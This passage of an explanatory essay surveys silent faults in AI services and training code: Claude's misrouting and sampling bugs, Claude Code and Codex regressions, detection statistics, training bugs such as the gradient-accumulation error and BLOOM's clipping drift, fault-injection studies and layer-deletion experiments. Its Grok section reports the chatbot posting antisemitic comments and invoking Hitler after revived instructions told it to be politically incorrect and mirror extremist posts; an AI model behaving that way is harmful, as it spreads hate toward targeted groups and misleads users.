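The earliest fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a language model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words and word fragments. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which happened to send many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The change seems to have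 been harmless in itself, but it made the existing fault up to twenty times as common.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Even at the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of this if each request had been routed independently. But the routing was "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. As a result, some people got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

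The other two faults affected the way the serving code picks each token. The model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the code turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

When the temperature setting $T$ is zero, the code takes the token with the highest score. Otherwise it samples, meaning it picks a token at random according to the probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's code considers only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least a threshold such as 0.99. Suppose a model is continuing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, "the" 0.03 and "located" 0.015, with the remaining 0.005 spread over thousands of other tokens. The first three add up to 0.995, so the code chooses among them and ignores the rest.

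On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its servers that use Google's TPU chips. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

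The remaining fault appeared when engineers removed some code they thought they no longer needed. In December 2024 they had noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Some parts of the program used more precise numbers than others, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it on 26 August 2025 when they released what they believed was a proper repair.

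The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the code used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. For certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. In the example above, it could have dropped "Paris" from the candidates even though the model had calculated every probability correctly.

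Debian's developer also removed a line that seemed unnecessary, but that bug caused the same damage every time. Anthropic's bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They later switched to an exact method that was slightly slower.

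Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by either of these two faults. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an earlier notice that mentioned a faulty rollout, which had degraded some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours. The misrouting had been going on for weeks by then.

### Old instructions in Grok, 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some code upstream of the chatbot, and the update unexpectedly brought a set of discarded instructions back into use, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements and not to follow mainstream opinion or the media blindly, as The Decoder reports. They also led it to copy the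 tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok. The company then removed the old code, refactored the system and published the chatbot's new system prompt, or instructions. The update had not changed the model's weights, so xAI didn't need to retrain it.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Over the 4 July weekend the company had deliberately edited Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* Elon Musk, who runs xAI, at first blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts". All three causes could have contributed, and it is hard to say from outside how much each one did. The size of the upstream update is also unknown,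 although the instructions it brought back seem to have been short.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which X users were served a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees. Anyone able to edit the few lines of that prompt could change what the chatbot posted.

### A default, a cache and a line of instructions, 2026

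Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made to Claude Code in March and April 2026. Anthropic says that none of them affected the API, which other companies' programs use to connect to Claude.

One change was to Claude Code's default setting for how much effort Claude spends reasoning before it answers. In February the default was high, and some users found that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic therefore lowered the default to medium on 4 March, after its own tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users could raise the setting again, but most left it alone, and many complained that the tool had become less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. Because the company had made this trade-off deliberately, whether the change "broke" anything is a matter of opinion.

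The second change did contain a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic released code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but increasingly without that record, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

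The faulty code had passed human and AI reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. When they later had Claude Opus 4.7 review the faulty change along with the related code, it found the bug, which the older Opus 4.6 missed.

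The third change comes closest to a pure one-line edit. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make the new Opus 4.7 less wordy. The line limited text between the model's actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, deleting lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they removed the line on 20 April.

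A prompt line that limits wordiness could plausibly make a model worse at programming. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so a model that has to write less may also reason less. But the damage was modest. Coding quality dropped 3% on one evaluation, and Anthropic says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes. Editor J (2026), in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, therefore overstates the harm by writing that the line had "broken" the model's coding quality.

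Anthropic's engineers edited an English prompt in roughly the way Petke and colleagues edited Java programs. Unlike most of the damaged Java programs, a prompt with a missing line still runs, so someone has to measure whether its answers are worse.

### Edits to Codex that made no difference

Unlike most incident reports, OpenAI's account of its programming tool Codex includes several harmless edits. Users had complained through the autumn of 2025 that Codex was getting worse. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that OpenAI's engineers found no single large cause. When they compared the exact text sent to the model over a period of months, they noticed that a software change had added two line breaks around the description of the model's tools. They concluded that this did not affect performance. They also evaluated two months of changes to the prompt and found no effect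 on performance.

These look like neutral prompt edits, although the evaluations could have missed a small effect, as Anthropic's did the following spring. They are still useful evidence that a model's behaviour doesn't depend on every character of its instructions.

The engineers found some smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so they took it out of service. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model can choose made it switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. The engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags to make problems easier to find, since each flag is another way two users' versions of Codex can differ.

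They missed at least one fault. On 1 October 2025, OpenAI had released a security change that stripped certain settings from the programs Codex started on a user's computer. Programs use those settings to find the libraries they need. Without them, a program often finds a different library and runs far more slowly, instead of stopping with an error (Fitch, 2026). Fitch, a user, reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a repair the next day. The slowdown did not come from the model's weights or instructions.

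### Sudden outages and gradual decline

AI services also have ordinary outages. On 3 February 2026, a configuration change at OpenAI put an unexpected type of data into an essential part of the system, and people couldn't log in to ChatGPT. Repeated attempts slowed the recovery in one region, but most regions were working within an hour and all within three, according to OpenAI (2026). In another incident, a rollout accidentally removed a resource the servers needed to route requests. OpenAI reports that successful conversation requests fell by about 35% at the worst point, and that the problem cleared by itself as new copies of the service started.

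Faults that make answers worse without stopping them have usually lasted much longer:

| Fault | What users noticed | Time until a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected data type, OpenAI | Failed logins, errors | Under 3 hours |
| Discarded instructions, Grok | Extremist posts | 16 hours |
| Length limit, Claude Code | Somewhat worse code | 4 days |
| Faulty TPU configuration, Claude | Stray foreign characters | 8 days |
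| Reasoning cleared every turn, Claude Code | Forgetfulness, repetition | 15 days |
| Misrouted requests, Claude | Worse answers for some people | 30 days |
| Stripped settings, Codex | Slow programs | 100 days |

Like the other faults, Grok's caused no crash, but its replies were public and so offensive that the problem was obvious without a statistical test. The length limit lasted only four days, partly because Anthropic was already investigating complaints about the two earlier changes.

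*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* compares Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, first reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others, and the AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve on average. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the service returned a bad answer without reporting an error, or a content filter malfunctioned. Immaturity may explain much of the gap, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and the study covers incidents only up to February 2024.

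### Why tests miss a small decline

Ordinary software can be tested by comparing its output with the one correct answer. This is harder with a language model, because most questions have many acceptable answers and sampling makes the model give different ones to the same question. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't completely remove this variation. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the model's probabilities still shift slightly from one request to the next, because they depend on which chip does the work and which other requests it is processing at the same time.

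Engineers therefore have to compare averages, and small differences in averages take a lot of tests to detect. Suppose a model solves half of its test tasks, and engineers run $n$ tasks before a change and $n$ after it. Chance alone typically makes the two scores differ by about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. For a real drop of size $d$ to be twice as large as that, they need

$$n = \frac{2}{d^2}$$

Detecting a drop of three percentage points takes about 2,200 tasks. When Claude's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, the score would have fallen by only 0.4 points even if every misrouted request had failed, and detecting that would have taken 125,000 tasks. In the fault's worst hour, about 300 tasks would have been enough. Comparing results task by task reduces these numbers somewhat, but engineers must also run the tests on the servers that customers use. Anthropic has since promised to run tests there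 continuously.

Anthropic found the decline harder to measure because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes and still passed the evaluation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had noticed problems. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Some people are always unhappy with a model's answers, and Willison notes that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

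A check for a specific symptom can be far more sensitive than an average score. Anthropic now tests for unexpected foreign characters before it releases a change. Each time the reasoning bug cleared reasoning, the system also had to process text that it would otherwise have stored, and Anthropic thinks this is why users reached their usage limits so quickly. Monitoring usage per session might have revealed the problem sooner than any measure of intelligence.

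Users have sometimes found such patterns themselves. *Mystery solved* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions before Anthropic explained its April problems. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes a similar audit of Codex. One user searched 390,195 recorded responses and found 3,363 in which the model had used exactly 516 reasoning tokens. Another gave the model the same hard problem ten times. The four attempts that stopped at 516 tokens were wrong, and the six that used 6,000 to 8,000 were right. Commenters suspected a token budget setting, because 516 is just above 512, a power of two. OpenAI had not explained the cause when the post appeared in July 2026.

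### Changes that nobody announces

Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect changes from outside. Some services will return, along with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest alternatives. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these numbers. They repeat this several times, average the number for each token, and do the same later. The test statistic is the average difference between the two sets:

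$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of different tokens seen, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the earlier and later averages for token $i$. The method estimates how large $S$ gets by chance by repeatedly shuffling the two sets of replies together, splitting them at random and recalculating $S$. In tests on small models, it could detect a single step of additional training. Running it every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods based on the model's written answers.

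The researchers used the method to monitor 189 model services from 10 providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, where users might have expected the most stability. None affected OpenAI's 19 services. The method can't show whether a change came from an edited weight, a new chip or a different system prompt, or whether it was an improvement or a fault. It also works only on services that return the probabilities, and only 23% of those the researchers tried did. Monitoring the API would have missed all three of the Claude Code problems in 2026, because they were in the program that sends requests to the API.

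Companies explain only some of these faults in public, as with ordinary outages. In May 2026, according to Editor J, the head of Codex admitted that GPT-5.5 had been giving Codex users worse results for two days because of a pair of bugs. Google fixed a fault that made Gemini 3.5 Flash repeat itself but did not give technical details, Nokiapoweruser reports. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, but Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

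## Faults in training code: collected bugs and injection experiments

A fault in training code affects the model's weights, unlike the faults in Claude's servers. The developers first have to discover that something is wrong, and then either train the model again or accept a worse one.

### Why the loss still falls

Each training step calculates a gradient through the program with its faults included, so training can adjust the weights to compensate for a faulty line, whereas an ordinary program has no such process. Suppose a mistaken line halves the output of one layer. Training will then tend to increase the weights in the next layer, and after enough steps they may roughly double and cancel the mistake. The loss falls the whole time, perhaps a little more slowly than it should.

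The rest of the network can't compensate for a fault in the data or the loss, because training then minimizes the wrong quantity. Wen and colleagues at Amazon, who also found the swapped rows and columns in gpt-oss-20b, report a fault of this kind in the training setup for GLM-5.3-Flash. The code that selects which tokens count towards the loss left out the token that ends a reply. The loss still fell as usual because the model learned from everything else in each conversation, but nothing trained it to end its replies.

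Another of their faults prevented most of the learning. To save memory, one setup stored the weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 0.000005, so a typical adjustment was too small to reach the next number, and the weight rounded back to its old value. In the sample Wen and colleagues checked, 92% of the weights a step should have changed stayed the same. The loss looked normal, presumably because the other 8% were enough to lower it.

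At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed every check for stable training. Watching complete runs was a good way to find crashes and stalls, but only one of the silent problems was first found that way.

### The averaging error of 2024

In October 2024 developers publicised an averaging error that affected many programs for training language models. It involved gradient accumulation, a way of saving memory. If a training step should use 32 texts but the chip has room for only 8, the program processes four batches of 8, adds up their gradients and adjusts the weights once. The result should be the same as processing all 32 together.

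Texts differ in length, however. Suppose one batch contains 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2, and another contains 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1. The correct loss averages over all 100 tokens, but the faulty code averaged the two batches:

$$\frac{10 \times 2 + 90 \times 1}{10 + 90} = 1.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{2 + 1}{2} = 1.5$$

The error affects the gradient as well as the reported loss, because both come from the same calculation. Each token should have a weight of 1/100, but the faulty code gives tokens in the short batch a weight of 1/20 and those in the long batch 1/180. A token in the short batch therefore has nine times as much influence as one in the long batch.

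Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, reproduced the error with their training tool Unsloth. Each step used 16 texts, and the loss rose as they split these into more batches. Their proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every text has the same total loss whatever its length. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can also be too low. If the two mean losses in the example are swapped, the correct average becomes 1.9 and the faulty one stays at 1.5. The faulty loss was probably too high in their runs because tokens in short texts are harder to predict, since the model has less earlier text to use.

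By their account, Zhaofeng first found the problem in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it a few days before they wrote about it. It persisted for three years because a single faulty run looks normal, and someone had to compare two runs that should have matched to see the error.

The repair in Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) replaces one line of the loss function with two, which add up the losses and divide by the total number of tokens. But muellerzr (2024) explains in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* that the function needs that total before it handles the first batch, so the training loop also has to load all the batches in advance. The same error arises when several chips share the texts, because each chip has only its own token count. Collecting the counts takes extra communication, and muellerzr leaves users to decide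 whether the small remaining inaccuracy is worth removing. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that the library still divides by the number of batches if a user's own loss function doesn't accept the token count.

Nobody in these accounts measured whether the finished models performed worse. Daniel and Michael compared the trained weights with those from a run without accumulation and found a distance of 0.0196 to 0.0286, of which rounding alone would explain 0.0068. So the error changed the weights, but it may have done little harm, particularly where the texts were similar in length.

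### 88 silent errors and the BLOOM fault

Jiang and colleagues gathered 88 silent training errors with known causes, including the missing `zero_grad()` call. Most came from public bug reports, and the rest came from user forums and company accounts. The users' own code caused 32% of the errors, and the training framework caused another 32%. Faulty mathematical routines and faulty hardware each caused 12%, and compilers that speed up training caused most of the rest. The collection includes only errors that had been explained well, so the percentages may understate the share of errors with causes that are hard to diagnose.

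Some of these faults were very small edits. One user's program resized images to 1,024 pixels square instead of 224, so each image had about 21 times as many pixels as intended. This slowed training badly, but the loss and accuracy kept changing as if training were working.

The most expensive example is BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 graphics chips over three and a half months. The model didn't fit on one chip, so the training code split most layers into pieces and gave each chip a piece. A few small layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a reasonable range, contained less than 1% of the weights. Splitting them would have saved little memory, so each chip had a complete copy.

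The copies should have stayed identical, but the library that adjusted the weights had a fault in gradient clipping, which shrinks an unusually large gradient so that one step can't move the weights too far. For the copied layers, clipping worked only on the first chip, so the chips adjusted their copies differently and the copies drifted apart.

Neither the loss nor the accuracy looked wrong. A plausible reason is that each chip's share of the other layers adapted to its own copy, so the model worked well while it stayed split. The trouble would have appeared when the developers merged the pieces into one file, which holds only one copy. They noticed the drift earlier by luck, while looking into a different error, after it had gone undetected for 10 days. Jiang and colleagues report that diagnosing and resolving it took 12 days, and also mention 9 days spent merging the weights and limiting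 the damage.

They later reproduced the fault in a small model to measure the effect of merging the mismatched copies. Merging raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3.3% on test data after 2,000 training steps and by 4.8% after 4,000. These figures suggest that the damage grows the longer the fault goes unnoticed, but they don't show how much merging would have harmed BLOOM itself.

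### Rules that should always hold

A simple check that compared the copies after every step would have caught the BLOOM fault at once. But it is hard to know in advance which of thousands of such checks to write. Jiang and colleagues built a program, TrainCheck, that works them out from examples.

TrainCheck runs training programs that are believed to be correct, such as official tutorials, and records which functions they call and how the weights change. It then proposes rules that fit a few general patterns, such as two things staying equal or one function call always coming before another. A rule for the missing `zero_grad()` call would be that the program clears old gradients before calculating new ones.

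Many rules hold only under certain conditions. In the example runs for BLOOM, pairs of weights that differed between chips outnumbered matching pairs by 38 to 1, because most layers were split. A method that kept only the rules that usually hold would have discarded the rule that catches the fault. TrainCheck looks for a property that separates the matching pairs from the others. It found a label that marks whether a layer is split, and derived the rule that unsplit weights must be equal on every chip. It needed only two chips and a small model to do this. When the researchers recreated the BLOOM fault, clipping first took effect in the second training step and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third.

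TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors, all within one step of the fault taking effect. Three methods that monitor the loss and similar measures together caught only two, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. A tool that checks the dimensions of the data caught one. On programs with no known faults, TrainCheck's false alarm rate stayed below 2% when it had five or six example programs.

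The two errors it missed were a miscalculation that ended training early and a fault in the code that saves the model. It also can't derive a rule for a feature that none of its examples use. The examples may also share a fault. Most training programs had the averaging error in 2024, so rules drawn from their official examples would probably not have flagged the faulty average.

### Comparing one step with a trusted run

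Another approach is to compare the training program with a simpler one that does the same calculation. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs a model on a single chip, where less can go wrong, and again with the work divided over many chips, starting from the same weights and data. After one step, it compares the numbers that each part of the network produced in the two runs.

The numbers never match exactly, because computers round and dividing the work changes the order of the additions. To estimate how much difference is normal, TTrace runs the single-chip version a second time with its inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error, and measures how much the change grows as it passes through the layers. A correct program should differ from the single-chip version by a similar amount. In the two faults that the researchers examined in detail, the difference was around a hundred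 times the basic rounding error.

TTrace detected 11 known faults in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training framework, and in a related library. It also found three new ones. For one fault, the researchers timed the usual method, which is to compare loss curves. The faulty curve took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to move 3% away from the correct one, while TTrace detected the fault in 54 seconds.

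Developers who compare training curves often allow a difference of a few percentage points, which is far too loose to catch some faults. In one of the problems at Amazon, training lost its count of completed steps whenever it stopped and resumed. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated correct runs differed by at most 0.02%.

A reference is useful only if it doesn't contain the same fault. Wen and colleagues point out that when a framework first supports a new model, all of its settings rely on the same new code, so comparing one setting with another can miss a mistake in that code. They compare the new code with the model developer's official release instead. Checks of individual parts against such references were the first to find 29 of their 32 silent problems.

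### Injecting faults on purpose

Researchers have to insert faults themselves to measure how often a fault has no effect, as in the experiments on ordinary programs.

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) traces the method of injecting faults to two earlier projects. DeepMutation (2018) altered training data or training programs, for example by mislabelling some of the data or removing a layer, and then retrained the models. It also edited models that were already trained. DeepCrime (2021) based its faults on mistakes developers had made, such as choosing a bad learning rate. It defined 35 kinds of fault and implemented 24 of them.

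The hard part is telling whether a fault changed anything. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, so two runs of the same correct program produce different models. Setting a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, can fix these choices but doesn't always make the results identical. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which identical runs with fixed seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. If a single run with a fault is one point less accurate, nobody can tell whether the fault caused the drop.

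Researchers therefore train both versions several times. Jahan (2026), in *Deep4ge*, followed DeepCrime's test and trained each version 15 times. A fault counted only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and if the effect size was at least 0.5:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean accuracy of correct version} - \text{mean accuracy of faulty version}}{\text{typical spread between runs}}$$

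If accuracy typically varies by two points from run to run, the fault has to shift the average by at least one point.

Jahan repaired 59 small programs from the question site Stack Overflow and inserted 27 kinds of fault, one at a time. Many were clearly single edits, such as changing the learning rate or removing an activation function, the step that lets a layer do more than multiply and add. The collection has 14,227 training runs, 9,845 of them faulty. It can't be used to estimate what share of faults were harmless, because Jahan discarded every fault that failed the test.

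It does show how hard the faults that passed are to detect from the training record. Changes to the optimiser (the part of the program that adjusts the weights) or to the layers left the typical loss curve close to the correct one throughout. Runs with a bad learning rate or a similar setting started with a high loss but typically caught up within about seven passes through the data. Every one of these faults had measurably changed the model's accuracy. Yet a classifier that received 30 measurements from every pass, including the loss, accuracy and gradients, scored only 0.568 at telling faulty runs from correct ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Jahan did not tune this classifier, and better ones may exist.

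### How many injected faults had no effect

Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, report how many faults had no detectable effect. The transformer is the type of network behind current language models, and its main component, attention, calculates how much each token should draw on every other token. The researchers took seven small transformers that other people had already trained on large amounts of text, each with at most 125 million weights, and trained them further on nine tasks. They inserted one fault at a time, from 52 kinds. Some faults set part of the attention calculation to zero, some gave the model access to words it was supposed to predict, and others multiplied a layer's weights by a wrong factor.

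They trained the correct and faulty versions with the same five seeds, which gave five differences in performance. If a fault has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so there are $2^5 = 32$ equally likely patterns of signs. The chance that all five differences favour the correct version is 1 in 32, or about 3%, which is below the usual 5% limit. The next most extreme result has a chance of 2 in 32, or about 6%, so a fault counted only if it made the model worse with every seed.

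| Type of model | Faults tested | Detectable effect | No detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders, which classified text | 1,955 | 1,598 | 357 (18%) |
| Decoders, which predicted the next word | 2,141 | 1,180 | 961 (45%) |
| All | 4,096 | 2,778 | 1,318 (32%) |

About a third of the faults made no difference that the test could detect. One kind was harmless by design because it only made the program use a slower method of calculating attention. The effects of others probably faded inside the network. Jahan and colleagues suggest that decoders tolerated errors in the attention scores because the next operation, softmax, absorbs part of the error when it turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The two groups also did different tasks with different measures of success, so the gap between 18% and 45% may have little to do with their design.

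The test surely missed some real damage. A fault that makes the model worse with 80% of seeds has a $0.8^5$, or about 33%, chance of doing so five times in a row, so the test would miss it two times out of three. By this reasoning, the true share of harmless faults is below 32%. A fault with no effect also had a 3% chance of being counted as damaging, a much smaller error.

These results also come from conditions that limit the harm a fault can do. The models had learned most of what they knew before anyone inserted a fault, and the faulty training was short. Nobody has repeated the experiment on the full training of a large model, because it would take too much computing time. The 54,850 runs used about 27,000 hours of chip time, or half an hour each, while BLOOM's training used nearly a million hours. Testing one fault this way at BLOOM's size would take ten complete runs, five correct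 and five faulty.

### How far injected faults resemble real ones

Researchers inject faults partly because real ones are hard to recreate. Ahmed and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 3% of the deep learning faults described on GitHub and Stack Overflow were reproducible. They assembled 86 reproducible faults, each with its repair, and asked whether injected faults make a model fail on the same inputs as the real fault does.

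For each fault they trained the repaired program, the faulty program and many artificially damaged versions, five times each. For every test input $t$ they calculated how often a version got it wrong when the repaired program got it right. With $p_M(t)$ for the injected fault and $p_F(t)$ for the real one, they used two measures:

$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(p_M, p_F)}{\sum_t p_M} \qquad\qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_t \min(p_M, p_F)}{\sum_t \max(p_M, p_F)}$$

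Suppose an injected fault always makes the model misjudge 10 images and the real fault always makes it misjudge 26, with 6 images in common. Coupling is 6 out of 10, or 0.6. Similarity is 6 out of the 30 images that either fault affects, or 0.2.

The better results were close to these invented numbers. Most kinds of fault injected before training had a median coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. Their median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Edits to models that had already finished training did worse on both measures. Faults injected before training had the highest similarity for 64 of the 86 real faults, although the researchers settled ties in favour of these injected faults.

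So an input that exposes an injected fault has a fair chance of exposing the real one, but the two faults mostly affect different inputs. Some mismatch is unavoidable because retraining alone changes which inputs a model gets wrong. Many of the real faults also combined several mistakes, whereas each injected fault was a single change. That difference matters less for a question about single edits than it did for Ahmed and colleagues. But the mismatch means that the 32% above applies to one list of artificial faults in small transformers, and there is no good way to convert it into the share of developers' mistakes that are harmless.

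### What a compiler and tests would have stopped

In the experiments on Java programs, the compiler rejected most of the damaged versions and the tests caught others. Training code has weaker versions of both safeguards. Like a compiler, libraries check for some mistakes, and they raise an error if the sizes of two matrices don't allow them to be multiplied, but this check missed the swapped matrices in gpt-oss-20b. Python also reports many errors only when it reaches the faulty line, and late failures waste a lot of computing time. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft study in which failures during a model's evaluation, usually one of the last stages, were 24% of the sampled program failures but used 81% of the computing time.

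A bigger difference is that a test of a whole training run has no correct model to compare with, so it can check only that the new model is good enough, and a model with a fault often is. Running the same operation on two kinds of hardware and comparing the results, a standard substitute for a known answer, can also fail badly. In another study that Wen and colleagues cite, comparing an ordinary processor with a graphics chip missed 30 of 31 silent bugs, presumably because both versions contained the same mistake.

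Individual parts of the training code are more like ordinary software. Two batches of 10 and 90 tokens have a correct average, and a five-line test would have caught the error in 2021. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* recommends writing a separate check for each use. Few developers did this, probably because it takes far more effort than watching a single loss curve.

Estimates of the share of known faults that are silent vary with how people looked for them. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 repaired bugs in four deep learning frameworks, of which 24.3% gave wrong results without a crash. Jahan and colleagues report that more than a third of faults in attention are silent. In Amazon's systematic search, 32 of 61 faults (52%) were silent. The software differed in each case, but the systematic search found the highest share, as one would expect if ordinary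 bug reports miss many silent faults.

The 32% of injected faults with no detectable effect looks similar to the result for ordinary programs, where 24% of the Java variants that compiled in Harrand and colleagues' experiment passed their tests. Both figures exclude edits that stopped the program from running. But a Java variant that failed its tests had given at least one wrong result, which a developer would have seen within minutes. Most of the 2,778 damaging faults in the transformers produced a working model that was somewhat worse, and the researchers knew this only because they had also trained an undamaged copy.

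## Experiments on trained networks: removing layers and single weights

A network's weights can adjust during training to make up for a faulty line in the training code, but nothing compensates for an edit to the weights after training. Even so, trained networks tolerate a great deal of damage. Researchers in the 1980s called this graceful degradation because a network's answers got gradually worse, rather than stopping, as they destroyed more of it. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues applied the idea in *Optimal Brain Damage*, which shrinks a network by deleting the weights whose removal should harm its performance least.

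### Deleting whole layers

A language model is a stack of layers, and researchers can delete a whole layer to see what still works. This is a far bigger edit than deleting a line of code, because one layer has about 7 million weights in the smallest version of GPT-2 and over 800 million in Meta's Llama-2-70B.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from eight models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion weights, and separately swapped neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, and the middle layers mattered least.

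Deleting the first layer ruined every model, so the 72 to 95% range evidently excludes it. Lad and colleagues think this layer finishes turning each token into the numbers that the rest of the network uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already found that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

Much of this tolerance comes from the way the layers connect. For each token, layer $\ell$ receives a long list of numbers $x_\ell$, calculates a correction $f_\ell$ and adds it to the list:

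$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Engineers call the path that carries the old list forward a skip connection. Because every layer only adds something, the final list is the starting list plus all the corrections:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum. It also changes the input to every later layer, so the deletion is safe only if that layer's correction was small. The *Tuned Lens* paper cites a 2016 study of image networks by Veit and colleagues that supports this explanation. The study found that networks with skip connections still worked after losing a layer, while networks without them did not.

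Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted many layers at once from seven models. They removed the block of layers whose output differed least from its input, then usually retrained the model briefly to repair the mismatch this created. As they removed more layers, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed nearly flat at first and then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed about 20% of the layers in the Qwen models, 25% in Phi-2, 35% in Mistral-7B and 45 to 55% in the Llama-2 models. Retraining improved these scores only modestly, so it doesn't explain why they stayed nearly flat at first.

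### What a missing layer damages

Some damage did not show up in the flat test scores. Gromov and colleagues found that the models got steadily worse at predicting ordinary text as they lost layers, and that removing any number of layers harmed mathematical reasoning.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, removing a different layer each time. For a few layers, this made almost no difference. Removing certain others sharply lowered the models' scores on school maths problems and programming tasks, but their summaries of news articles stayed about as good as before.

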